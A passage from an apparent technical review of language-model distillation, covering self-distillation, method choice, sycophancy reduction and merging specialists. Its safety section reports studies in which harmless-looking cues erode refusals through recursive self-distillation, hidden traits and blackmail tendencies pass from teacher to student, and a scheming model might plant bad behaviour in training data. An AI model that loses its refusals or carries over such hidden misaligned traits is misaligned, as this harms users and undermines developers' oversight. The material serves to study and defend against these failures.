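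- **Stopping and tool use:** the combined probability of all end markers on a fixed set of prefixes, and the numbers of valid, missing and unwanted tool calls.
- **Privileged context:** accuracy with and without the original prompt, and the share of answers that mention text the user cannot see.

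## Unwanted behaviour that distillation passes on or creates

A student can pick up a flaw from its teacher even when the flaw does not show in the training text. Self-distillation can also make a model that refuses dangerous requests start complying with them, even when the teacher's extra context is harmless.

### How self-distillation can erode refusals

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with 20 harmful prompts that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B either refused or answered safely. The teacher and student were the same model, but only the teacher had a short cue in its context, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After each update, the slightly changed model became both student and teacher, so it produced the next answers and scores.

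The off-policy version minimised forward KL on answers that the teacher generated with the cue in its context. The on-policy version minimised reverse KL on the student's answers, with the cue added to the teacher's context as feedback.

The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests that did not include the training prompts. With "Excellent" as the cue, off-policy training raised compliance from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B (after about 120 updates) and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. On-policy training with the same cue raised it to between 47% and 57%, and the cue "I like Owls" raised it to 73% for Qwen3 14B. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this progressive misalignment. Scores for school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so ordinary ability tests would not have detected it.

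When the researchers put the cues in the original models' prompts, compliance stayed about the same or fell, so neither cue was a disguised instruction to comply. Training with a control cue, "Do not help with my request", also lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged, so the outcome depends on the cue.

These figures are close to a worst case because, for each run, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the most harmful compliance on validation questions, after excluding those that often produced broken text. They treated the control cue the same way, so the difference between cues is still informative. The gap between off-policy and on-policy training is harder to interpret, because the runs also differed in KL direction, learning rate and number of updates.

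### Why a renewed teacher is riskier than a frozen one

Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher and kept distilling its original 20 safe answers. SFT on those answers slightly lowered compliance.

A simplified calculation shows how renewing the teacher could make the difference. Suppose the student copies the teacher perfectly in each round, and the cue f always changes the relative probabilities of answers by the same factors. After n rounds, the result is:

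$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{n}$$

With a frozen teacher, the exponent stays at 1 however long training lasts. If the model initially complies with a harmful request 0.1% of the time and the cue multiplies the odds of this by 1.5, a frozen teacher would raise the rate to 0.15%, while a renewed teacher would raise it to 5.5% after 10 rounds and 77% after 20. The renewed teacher's effect follows the earlier formula for moving a student past its teacher, with λ equal to n.

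Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism. Their trained models differed from the original mainly in the first few tokens of each answer, where earlier research found that safety training has most of its effect. But the cues did not make the original models more compliant, so a small push towards compliance, repeated many times, is at most part of the explanation. Nobody yet knows which harmless cues will cause the problem.

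Most of the self-distillation methods described earlier use a frozen or slowly updated teacher instead. A slowly updated teacher might still drift in the same way over a longer run.

### Friendly users, larger models and harmless prompts

The problem also appeared with feedback that resembled real conversation. Qwen3 8B played either an encouraging learner or a practical-minded user, and was told to accept refusals and not press for an answer. Compliance with the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy version, the simulated user had to praise whatever the model wrote, so it would also have praised any later unsafe answers. This is a concern for methods that learn from users' follow-up messages, such as the one Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed.

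Larger models were affected more. With "Excellent" and off-policy training, compliance fell slightly for Qwen3 0.6B but rose by 64 points for Qwen3 32B. Smaller models started out more compliant, which left less room for an increase. Larger models also respond more strongly to text in their context, the same ability that makes them better teachers in self-distillation.

Self-distillation on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. To find harmless prompts that did cause it, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated which updates would make the model prefer an already misaligned model's answers to harmful requests. They also mixed harmful prompts with random harmless ones. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent".

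| Training prompts | Qwen3 14B, off-policy | Qwen3 14B, on-policy | Phi-4 14B, off-policy | Phi-4 14B, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |
| Specially selected harmless prompts only | 83% | 53% | 70% | 70% |

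Adding harmless prompts therefore gave little reliable protection. Each mixture had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The last row shows that harmless prompts can cause the problem, but a developer would be unlikely to pick such a set by accident.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from training data unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of the experiment that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

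Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on a shared starting model. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), it covers a single small training step taken from the weights that student and teacher have in common. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose earlier training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an unrelated prompt, let the matrix J describe how small changes in the weights affect the logits. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by JΔ. One step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and:

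$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never moves it in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly in the same direction, whatever the prompt is about. If that change gave the teacher a preference for owls, the student moves towards that preference too. The argument does not apply when the two models start from different weights, because Δ is then no longer a small difference between them.

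Traits can also pass between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models on numbers written by teachers with a favourite animal. When the student and teacher came from the same model, 97% of students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pre-training data, the share was 19%, still far above chance, but the median gain was only 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models.

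Part of the transfer came from how often each number appeared in the teacher's output. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to training only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights.

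The student may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student could come to prefer a different colour to its teacher's favourite. Abilities can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, and the student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. Hidden flaws in a teacher can pass to a student in the same way.

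### Whether on-policy training prevents the transfer

Hidden traits can still pass from teacher to student in on-policy distillation through the teacher's scores, even though the student never trains on the teacher's text.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with teachers they had fine-tuned to give one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The students started from the same original model and trained on harmless prompts. For SFT and off-policy distillation, a separate model removed any harmful answers from the teacher's output. On-policy distillation compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the sampled tokens only. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave coherent but harmful or misleading answers after training. The rate was 6.7% before training, and the teachers averaged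 83.3%.

| Method | After training on general prompts | After training on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation on full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On general prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT and nearly as much as off-policy distillation. In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues removed the student's occasional bad answers before every update, discarding 15% to 20% of the text. The student became just as misaligned, so distillation was not simply reinforcing those answers.

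Students' misalignment depended more on the teacher than on which model wrote the training answers. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring had written the answers itself, its students had an average misalignment rate of 52.8%. The rate was 51.7% when a model misaligned on sports summaries had written them. With all three methods, well-behaved teachers also brought misaligned students close to the original model's level of misalignment, even though the prompts had no particular connection with safety.

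Tang and colleagues show one way a teacher can pass on a trait through its scores. Their students continued passages of ordinary text, from which the researchers had screened out the target animal and related words, and the teacher scored the whole vocabulary at each position. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The text did not mention bears, but the teacher placed bear-related tokens among its ten most probable more than a hundred times as often as the original model did.

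In a version that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Some transfer remained when student and teacher came from the same model, but almost none did when a 160-million-parameter model taught a 410-million-parameter one. Much of the transfer between different models therefore seems to come from the teacher directly favouring the animal's name, which a developer who checks only the student's text will not see.

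### Can selected data leave bad tendencies behind?

In 2025, Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argued that distillation could remove misalignment. A developer training a powerful model may have to use whatever data works, including reinforcement learning tasks on which the model learns to cheat. Once the model is capable, it can easily produce examples on almost any task. The developer could choose tasks that show its abilities but not its cheating, filter the answers, and use them to train a weaker model that they trust. That student could be the original base model, since copying the results of reinforcement learning takes far less compute than repeating it.

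Redwood Research also lists ways this could fail. Filters might miss subtle bad behaviour, or a scheming model might deliberately plant it in the data. Harmless answers might reveal so much about the strong model that the student develops the same internal structure. The problem might also come from something other than the data, such as a general tendency for capable models to become misaligned when trained this way.

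Filtering the training data has worked poorly in practice. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to 10,000 prompts. The student doubted that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in an artificial test. Dropping the roughly 700 prompts whose answers mentioned dates had almost no effect on the doubts about the year, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers eliminated the doubts. Similarly, dropping about 500 role-playing prompts had almost no effect on the blackmail, but replacing the answers to them eliminated it.

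*Open distillation of hereditary traits* repeated the blackmail experiment with public models. Training on a Gemma model's answers raised a Nemotron model's blackmail rate from 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-playing prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's lowered it to 9%. After a deletion, the student has to generalise from the teacher's other answers, whereas replacements show it what to do instead.

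Google DeepMind regards its results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the student and teacher started from different weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer between unrelated models, which weakens this argument, though milder forms of the same behaviour in the remaining answers could also explain the results.

Redwood's own experiments were more successful. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave a Qwen teacher a hidden preference for an animal and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on its answers to chat requests and mathematics problems. They removed all references to the animal and tried several ways of blocking the preference while still passing on the teacher's mathematical skill.

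| Change to the training data | Student names the animal as its favourite | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None: 16,000 examples, each used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, each used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Answers paraphrased as a whole | 5% | 53% |

Repeating fewer examples worked best, perhaps because the student memorised particular wordings rather than learning the faint pattern they shared. This may not work for on-policy distillation. When Tang and colleagues reused a few hundred student-written texts many times, the preference still transferred about 90% as strongly as with 20,000 different texts. Repeated training on a fixed set of answers also risks teacher hacking.

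Prasanna and colleagues also had success with a system prompt that told the student during training that it loved the animal. The aim is for the student to link the preference to that prompt, which is absent when the model is in use. Vaguer prompts worked less well, so the developer has to know which trait to block. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method that needs no description of the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed a habit of answering in French while keeping much of the intended gain in mathematics. These results don't show that distillation can remove serious misalignment, because an animal preference or a choice of language is much simpler than a disposition to deceive.

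A flaw that transfers to the student can be useful evidence about the teacher. Prasanna and colleagues took models trained to hide a tendency and distilled them into the model they were built from. When asked directly, the students admitted the tendency 65% of the time, compared with 22% for their teachers. The 65% is the highest rate across checkpoints, so it exaggerates the gap. A smaller student that did not share the teacher's starting model admitted the tendency only 18% of the time.

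### Distillation after unlearning

Unlearning is training that tries to remove a specific ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. It often only suppresses the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling the model into a new network can make the removal last longer.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's probabilities almost exactly. The first model still relearned Korean quickly when fine-tuned on Korean text, while a randomly initialised student trained on the same probabilities learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still has a hidden ability in its weights.

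A developer usually has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean with standard unlearning methods and distilled the result into a random network. This also made relearning much slower. To reduce the cost, they tried damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale and α controls how much of the old model is lost. A larger α makes the removal more robust but requires more distillation to restore the useful abilities. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

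Ordinary on-policy distillation is unlikely to give the same protection. It normally starts from a trained student, because a randomly initialised network cannot write text worth scoring. The trained student's weights may still contain the unwanted ability. Self-distillation has the same weakness because it keeps the original weights.

The evidence is also weaker for realistic models. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, using a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. Relearning became slower, but the model's general knowledge score fell by about 5%, and other methods gave a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training.

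## Choosing and combining methods

A developer can usually choose a method by answering four questions in order, starting with the one that takes the least time and computing to answer. Trying a prompt takes minutes, while reinforcement learning can use ten times as much computing time as distillation from an existing teacher.

1. Can a prompt already produce the behaviour? If so, use on-policy self-distillation with the prompt as the teacher's privileged context. It needs no second model and no written examples.
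2. Is there a better model whose token probabilities the developer can read? If so, use on-policy distillation from that model, because it can score every token the student writes. If the model returns only text, SFT on its answers is the simplest substitute.
3. Can a program, a person or another model check success? If so, use reinforcement learning, which needs no model that already behaves well. If people can compare answers but not score them consistently, preference optimisation suits the data better.
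4. Does the behaviour lie outside what the student ever writes? If so, begin with SFT on examples of it, or with forward KL on a teacher's text, and then continue with the method chosen above. On-policy methods can only act on text that the student produces.

If the first three answers are all no, the developer has to write examples and use SFT. If several are yes, the developer can combine signals.

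Suppose an assistant agrees with users' false claims, a fault known as sycophancy. When a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it must be, the assistant estimates a width instead of correcting the claim. The developer wants it to correct false claims and still accept true ones. The studies of sycophancy cited below used SFT, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, so the argument for using on-policy distillation here relies on results for other behaviours.

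### Measuring the prompted teacher

An instruction may not work. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), prompts telling Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models that a question might contain incorrect information raised accuracy by only 1.6% to 3.6%, while the paper's reinforcement learning method raised it by 31.9% to 46.4%. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

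A simple test is to ask the model about each of a few hundred facts in three ways: with no claim from the user, with a false claim and with a true one. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

| | Correct with no claim | Agrees with false claim | Accepts true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 82% | 41% | 96% |
| "Challenge what the user says" | 80% | 6% | 71% |
| "Work out what is true before considering the user's view" | 83% | 12% | 94% |

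The instruction to challenge the user reduces agreement with false claims the most, but a model prompted with it makes a worse teacher, because the student would also learn to contradict users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this side effect. The developer should also start some answers with a sycophantic opening, such as "You're right", and check that the prompted model still corrects the false claim, because the teacher will have to score many answers that begin this way during training.

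Removing text from the prompt can also produce a teacher. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model answer questions without the user's opinion, then used SFT to train it to give the same answers when the opinion was present. An on-policy version, which they did not test, would let the student answer the full prompt and score each token with:

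$$a_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x_{\text{without claim}}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x_{\text{with claim}}, y_{<t})$$

This would suit multiple-choice questions better than conversation. If the teacher's prompt leaves out the claim, the teacher has nothing to correct, so it would penalise a good reply such as "That is a common belief, but it isn't true". For conversation, the prompt needs to include both the claim and an instruction.

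### Training prompts, test formats and when to stop

The best training prompts use facts that the student gets right when the user makes no claim. If the student then agrees with a false claim, it does so because of the claim rather than because it doesn't know the fact. The developer can rank these prompts by how much the instruction changes the answer, since choosing requests in a similar way accounted for much of PolicyAlign's benefit. Many of the prompts should contain true claims, so that the student is also trained on cases where agreeing is right.

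Irpan and colleagues built their training set from three collections of questions, adding a statement that the user preferred a wrong answer. They measured sycophancy on MMLU with such statements added, and general knowledge on MMLU without them. SFT on the model's own fresh answers beat SFT on older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo for every model, apart from one tie on sycophancy. DPO worked extremely well on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but was the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers should therefore compare methods on the model they plan to release.

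New questions in the old wording cannot reveal whether a model has merely learned to ignore phrases like "I like answer A". The developer should therefore keep some formats out of training altogether, such as:

- a user who objects repeatedly over several turns
- a false claim attributed to an expert
- a false claim inside a request to draft an email
- a request for feedback on the user's own flawed work

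Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Pressure, What Pressure?* after training five models with GRPO. Their reward had separate terms for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding agreement for its own sake and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a form of pressure not used in training.

The developer needs one held-out format for comparing checkpoints and deciding when to stop, and another to use only once, at the end. Irpan and colleagues ranked their models by the harmonic mean of two scores, which favours models that do well on both. A model that resists 90% of false claims but answers only 60% of ordinary questions correctly gets 72%, while one with scores of 80% and 75% gets 77%. Training can stop when the harmonic mean has not improved for several checks, or earlier if the assistant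 begins to reject true claims.

The distillation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled a teacher into a Qwen3 student that had already improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The student moved closer to the teacher while its accuracy fell from 38.5% to 28.4%.

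### If no prompt works

If every instruction leaves the assistant either too agreeable or too contrary, the developer looks for a better model, preferably from the same family, and tests it in the same three ways. A larger model may not help. In Acikgoz and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 32.7% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher but 29.3% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Before training, they measured the share of the student's tokens to which each teacher gave a higher probability than the student did. The teacher with the highest share was the best for two of their three students.

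If no suitable teacher exists, reinforcement learning is possible with an answer key. The reward should cover responses to true claims as well as false ones, or an assistant that always disagrees will receive the maximum reward.

If the student almost never contradicts a user, a short round of SFT on good corrections comes first. Acikgoz and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after 75 to 150 steps, around when held-out loss stopped falling. The examples must come from a source at least as good as the student. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), SFT on answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter specialist lowered the peak scores students later reached through distillation. The drop was 6.6 points for the student with 3 billion parameters, 15.7 for the one with 7 billion and 19.4 for the one with 14 billion.

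### Adding a reward to distillation

The most direct way to combine a checker with a teacher T is to add their signals, with a weight μ on the distillation term:

$$J(S) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T)$$

This is the objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the teacher in place of the reference model. The ideal student therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to T(y|x) exp(r/μ). Suppose the teacher corrects a false claim 60% of the time and each correction earns a reward of 1. The ideal student corrects it 71% of the time at μ = 2 and 92% at μ = 0.5, so the reward can make up for some of the teacher's faults.

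Distillation and reinforcement learning signals can interfere with each other when combined. KDRL, a 2025 method, adds a reverse KL term to GRPO. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) reports that KDRL failed to converge when the student and teacher came from the same family, although distillation and reinforcement learning each improved steadily on their own. The paper's own method, which adds teacher guidance to reinforcement learning, reached an average accuracy of 58.0% with its best teacher, higher than reinforcement learning without a teacher.

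The teacher's style still matters when training also uses a reward. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had also learned to write short answers. Using the brief teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, perhaps because the student needed the steps that the teacher skipped.

### Using a checker to decide when to trust the teacher

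A checker can also choose which of the teacher's scores to use. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (RG-OPD) and Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, who call their method RA-OPD, apply nearly the same rule:

| Student's answer | Teacher finds it more probable than the student does | Teacher finds it less probable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Train on it | Drop it |
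| Wrong | Drop it | Train on it |

RA-OPD averages the log-ratios over the answer to get G. It sets R to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and keeps the answer if (2R − 1)G is at least zero. The program already has the student's text and the teacher's probabilities, so the only extra thing the rule needs is a checker. In the sycophancy case, the rule would drop an answer that accepts a false claim if the teacher favours that answer.

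With Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, RA-OPD averaged 45.9% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for ordinary on-policy distillation. RG-OPD raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average on six tests from 44.0% to 46.9%. But the trained student scored 48.6% on the instruction-following test IFEval, below the untrained student's 52.1%. A mathematics checker does not measure abilities such as instruction-following, so it cannot prevent them from declining.

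The rule may also do more to discourage mistakes than to reinforce correct answers. The total log-ratio averages to minus the reverse KL over the student's own text, so most answers tend to have a negative G, especially early in training. When G is negative, the rule keeps wrong answers and drops correct ones.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, weight individual tokens instead of dropping whole answers:

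1. Take a temporary distillation step.
2. Sample new answers from the changed student and use their rewards to estimate which changes to the weights would raise the reward.
3. Give each token in the original answers a higher weight if its distillation update points in that direction, and a lower or even negative weight if it points the other way.
4. Undo the temporary step and take a real one with the new weights.

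With the same total number of sampled answers, the method beat the best alternative on six mathematics tests by 6.5 points with Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.5 points with Qwen3-4B. A simpler version without the temporary step led by 3.55 points with Qwen3-4B, so adding that step is not always worthwhile.

The checker can also test the teacher before training. In *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), the teacher attempts each problem. If its attempts are reliable, the student learns by distillation from the teacher, and otherwise by GRPO. When training covered several subjects, this raised average scores by 1.14 points for a 4-billion-parameter student and 0.95 points for a 35-billion-parameter one.

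However, a teacher's scores can still be useful on problems it gets wrong. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, students gained slightly more from problems that both teachers got wrong than from problems that both got right. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that methods of this kind use fixed rules to adjust the teacher's signal based on a verdict on the whole answer. All of these methods also need an automatic checker, which a developer may have for factual claims but not for opinions or feedback on an essay.

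### Pushing beyond the teacher

Yang and colleagues use the name ExOPD for distillation with a reward factor λ above 1, which moves the target past the teacher. It also works with several teachers. When they merged their mathematics and programming specialists into one student, the student scored 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming with λ = 1.25, compared with 46.0% and 61.2% for the specialists and 46.4% and 60.6% for ordinary distillation. Gan and colleagues used ExOPD as a baseline and also found that it improved on ordinary distillation, scoring 42.4% compared with 40.7% with Qwen3-4B-Base, though RA-OPD did better.

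When the teacher is larger than the student, Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the teacher's change from its own version before reinforcement learning rather than from the student. The reward then excludes the difference between two unrelated starting models. This improved results further, but few developers have access to that earlier version.

Extrapolation magnifies the teacher's faults as well as its strengths. Suppose the original assistant accepts 40% of false claims and 95% of true ones, while the prompted teacher accepts 10% and 90%. If each reply can only accept or reject the claim, the ideal student at λ = 1.25 accepts 6.6% of false claims but only 88.2% of true ones. If the teacher rejects too many true claims, the developer should fix that before raising λ.

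Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, refine the method of Feng and colleagues, which applies a weaker model's change during reinforcement learning to a stronger student. They add a checkpoint from the middle of the weaker model's training. At each prefix, they compare how the weaker model's next-token preferences changed before and after that checkpoint, and ignore the overall change if the two changes point in opposite directions. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher that scored 56.1% in mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 59.2%, compared with 57.6% under the original method.

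### Distilling before reinforcement learning

Distillation can also prepare a student for reinforcement learning. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to prepare 8-billion-parameter Qwen students in different ways, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The text results are averages over eight tests and the image results over twenty.

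| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Text model** | | |
| None | 36.5% | 51.9% |
| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 37.8% | 47.5% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 37.0% | 59.2% |
| **Image and text model** | | |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 60.7% | 63.0% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 60.2% | 64.9% |

On text, the student that scored highest before reinforcement learning scored lowest after it. On images and text, the student trained with reverse KL led by half a point before reinforcement learning and trailed by almost two points afterwards. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar reversal between the two divergences in mathematics. These comparisons vary the training method but not the teacher, so they do not show whether the teacher that produces the best student before reinforcement learning also produces the best one after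 it.

Acikgoz and colleagues also found that on-policy distillation prepared students for reinforcement learning better than SFT did. From similar starting accuracies, the distilled students reached 38.5% to 43.1% after 260 steps of reinforcement learning, while the SFT students reached 33.4% to 36.8%. Within a single distillation run, however, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning was also the best starting point for it, so a low initial score is not an advantage in itself.

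The reason for the benefit is unclear. In Dong and colleagues' text experiment, the untrained and distilled students could each solve about 80% of problems within 64 attempts, so distillation had not greatly increased the number of problems the student could solve. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moves the student towards the teacher while leaving it uncertain enough to explore. But in Acikgoz and colleagues' experiments, the two groups of students had overlapping entropy and still ended with very different results. The safest way to choose between candidates is to run reinforcement learning briefly from each.

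### What developers do

Many developers now train a separate specialist for each subject and merge the specialists by on-policy distillation, which avoids the forgetting that comes from training on several subjects in turn. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, describes training each specialist with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then using more than ten of them to teach a single student. Each of the student's answers is scored against the specialist for its subject. DeepSeek computes reverse KL over the full vocabulary because this gives steadier gradients than scoring only the sampled token.

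The table draws on Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a review of other developers' reports. The description of Nemotron-Cascade 2 comes from Acikgoz and colleagues instead.

| Model | Teachers | Purpose of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | A specialist for each subject | Merging skills |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists | Merging skills |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Specialists in several subjects | Merging skills, in alternation with reinforcement learning |
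| GLM-5 | Earlier checkpoints of the same model | Restoring skills lost during reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3 | A larger model | Training smaller models |
| Composer 2.5 | The same model with a hint in its prompt | Producing the behaviour without the hint |

According to Zhang, MiMo-V2-Flash can also add rewards for correct results to the teachers' scores, so at least one of these pipelines uses a weighted sum.

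*Train4Merge* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists should be trained with SFT or reinforcement learning before they teach a student. On phone-operating tasks, specialists trained with SFT succeeded 22.8% of the time and their students 19.9%, while specialists trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 23.4% of the time and their students 24.2%. When specialists in three subjects taught one student, the student averaged 60.0% if the specialists were trained with reinforcement learning and 59.0% if they were trained with SFT. Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes a specialist's weights less, so a student with the same starting point can follow the specialist more easily.

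Merging has limits that can go undetected in tests on the specialists' own subjects. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) merged specialists that had trained on mathematics problems of different difficulty. The merged models improved on the easier tests, but on harder competition problems they scored on average 11.2 points below the model they started from. A single model trained on all the data with reinforcement learning fell further, by 15.7 points. Part of this decline comes from how the researchers sorted the tests, since they counted a test as outside the training distribution only if at least one specialist had become worse at it. But the student also fell below its starting level on these tests when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student at most of them.

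A model that learns skills from separate teachers may not be able to combine them. After learning from one teacher for programming and another for long documents, a student improved on tests of each skill, but on programming tasks that involved long documents it did no better than before and worse than either teacher. A developer who merges a specialist in resisting false claims with one in mathematics should therefore also test how the merged model responds to users who insist on a wrong step in a proof. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, combining a stronger teacher with a broader set of training prompts eliminated the losses outside the training distribution.
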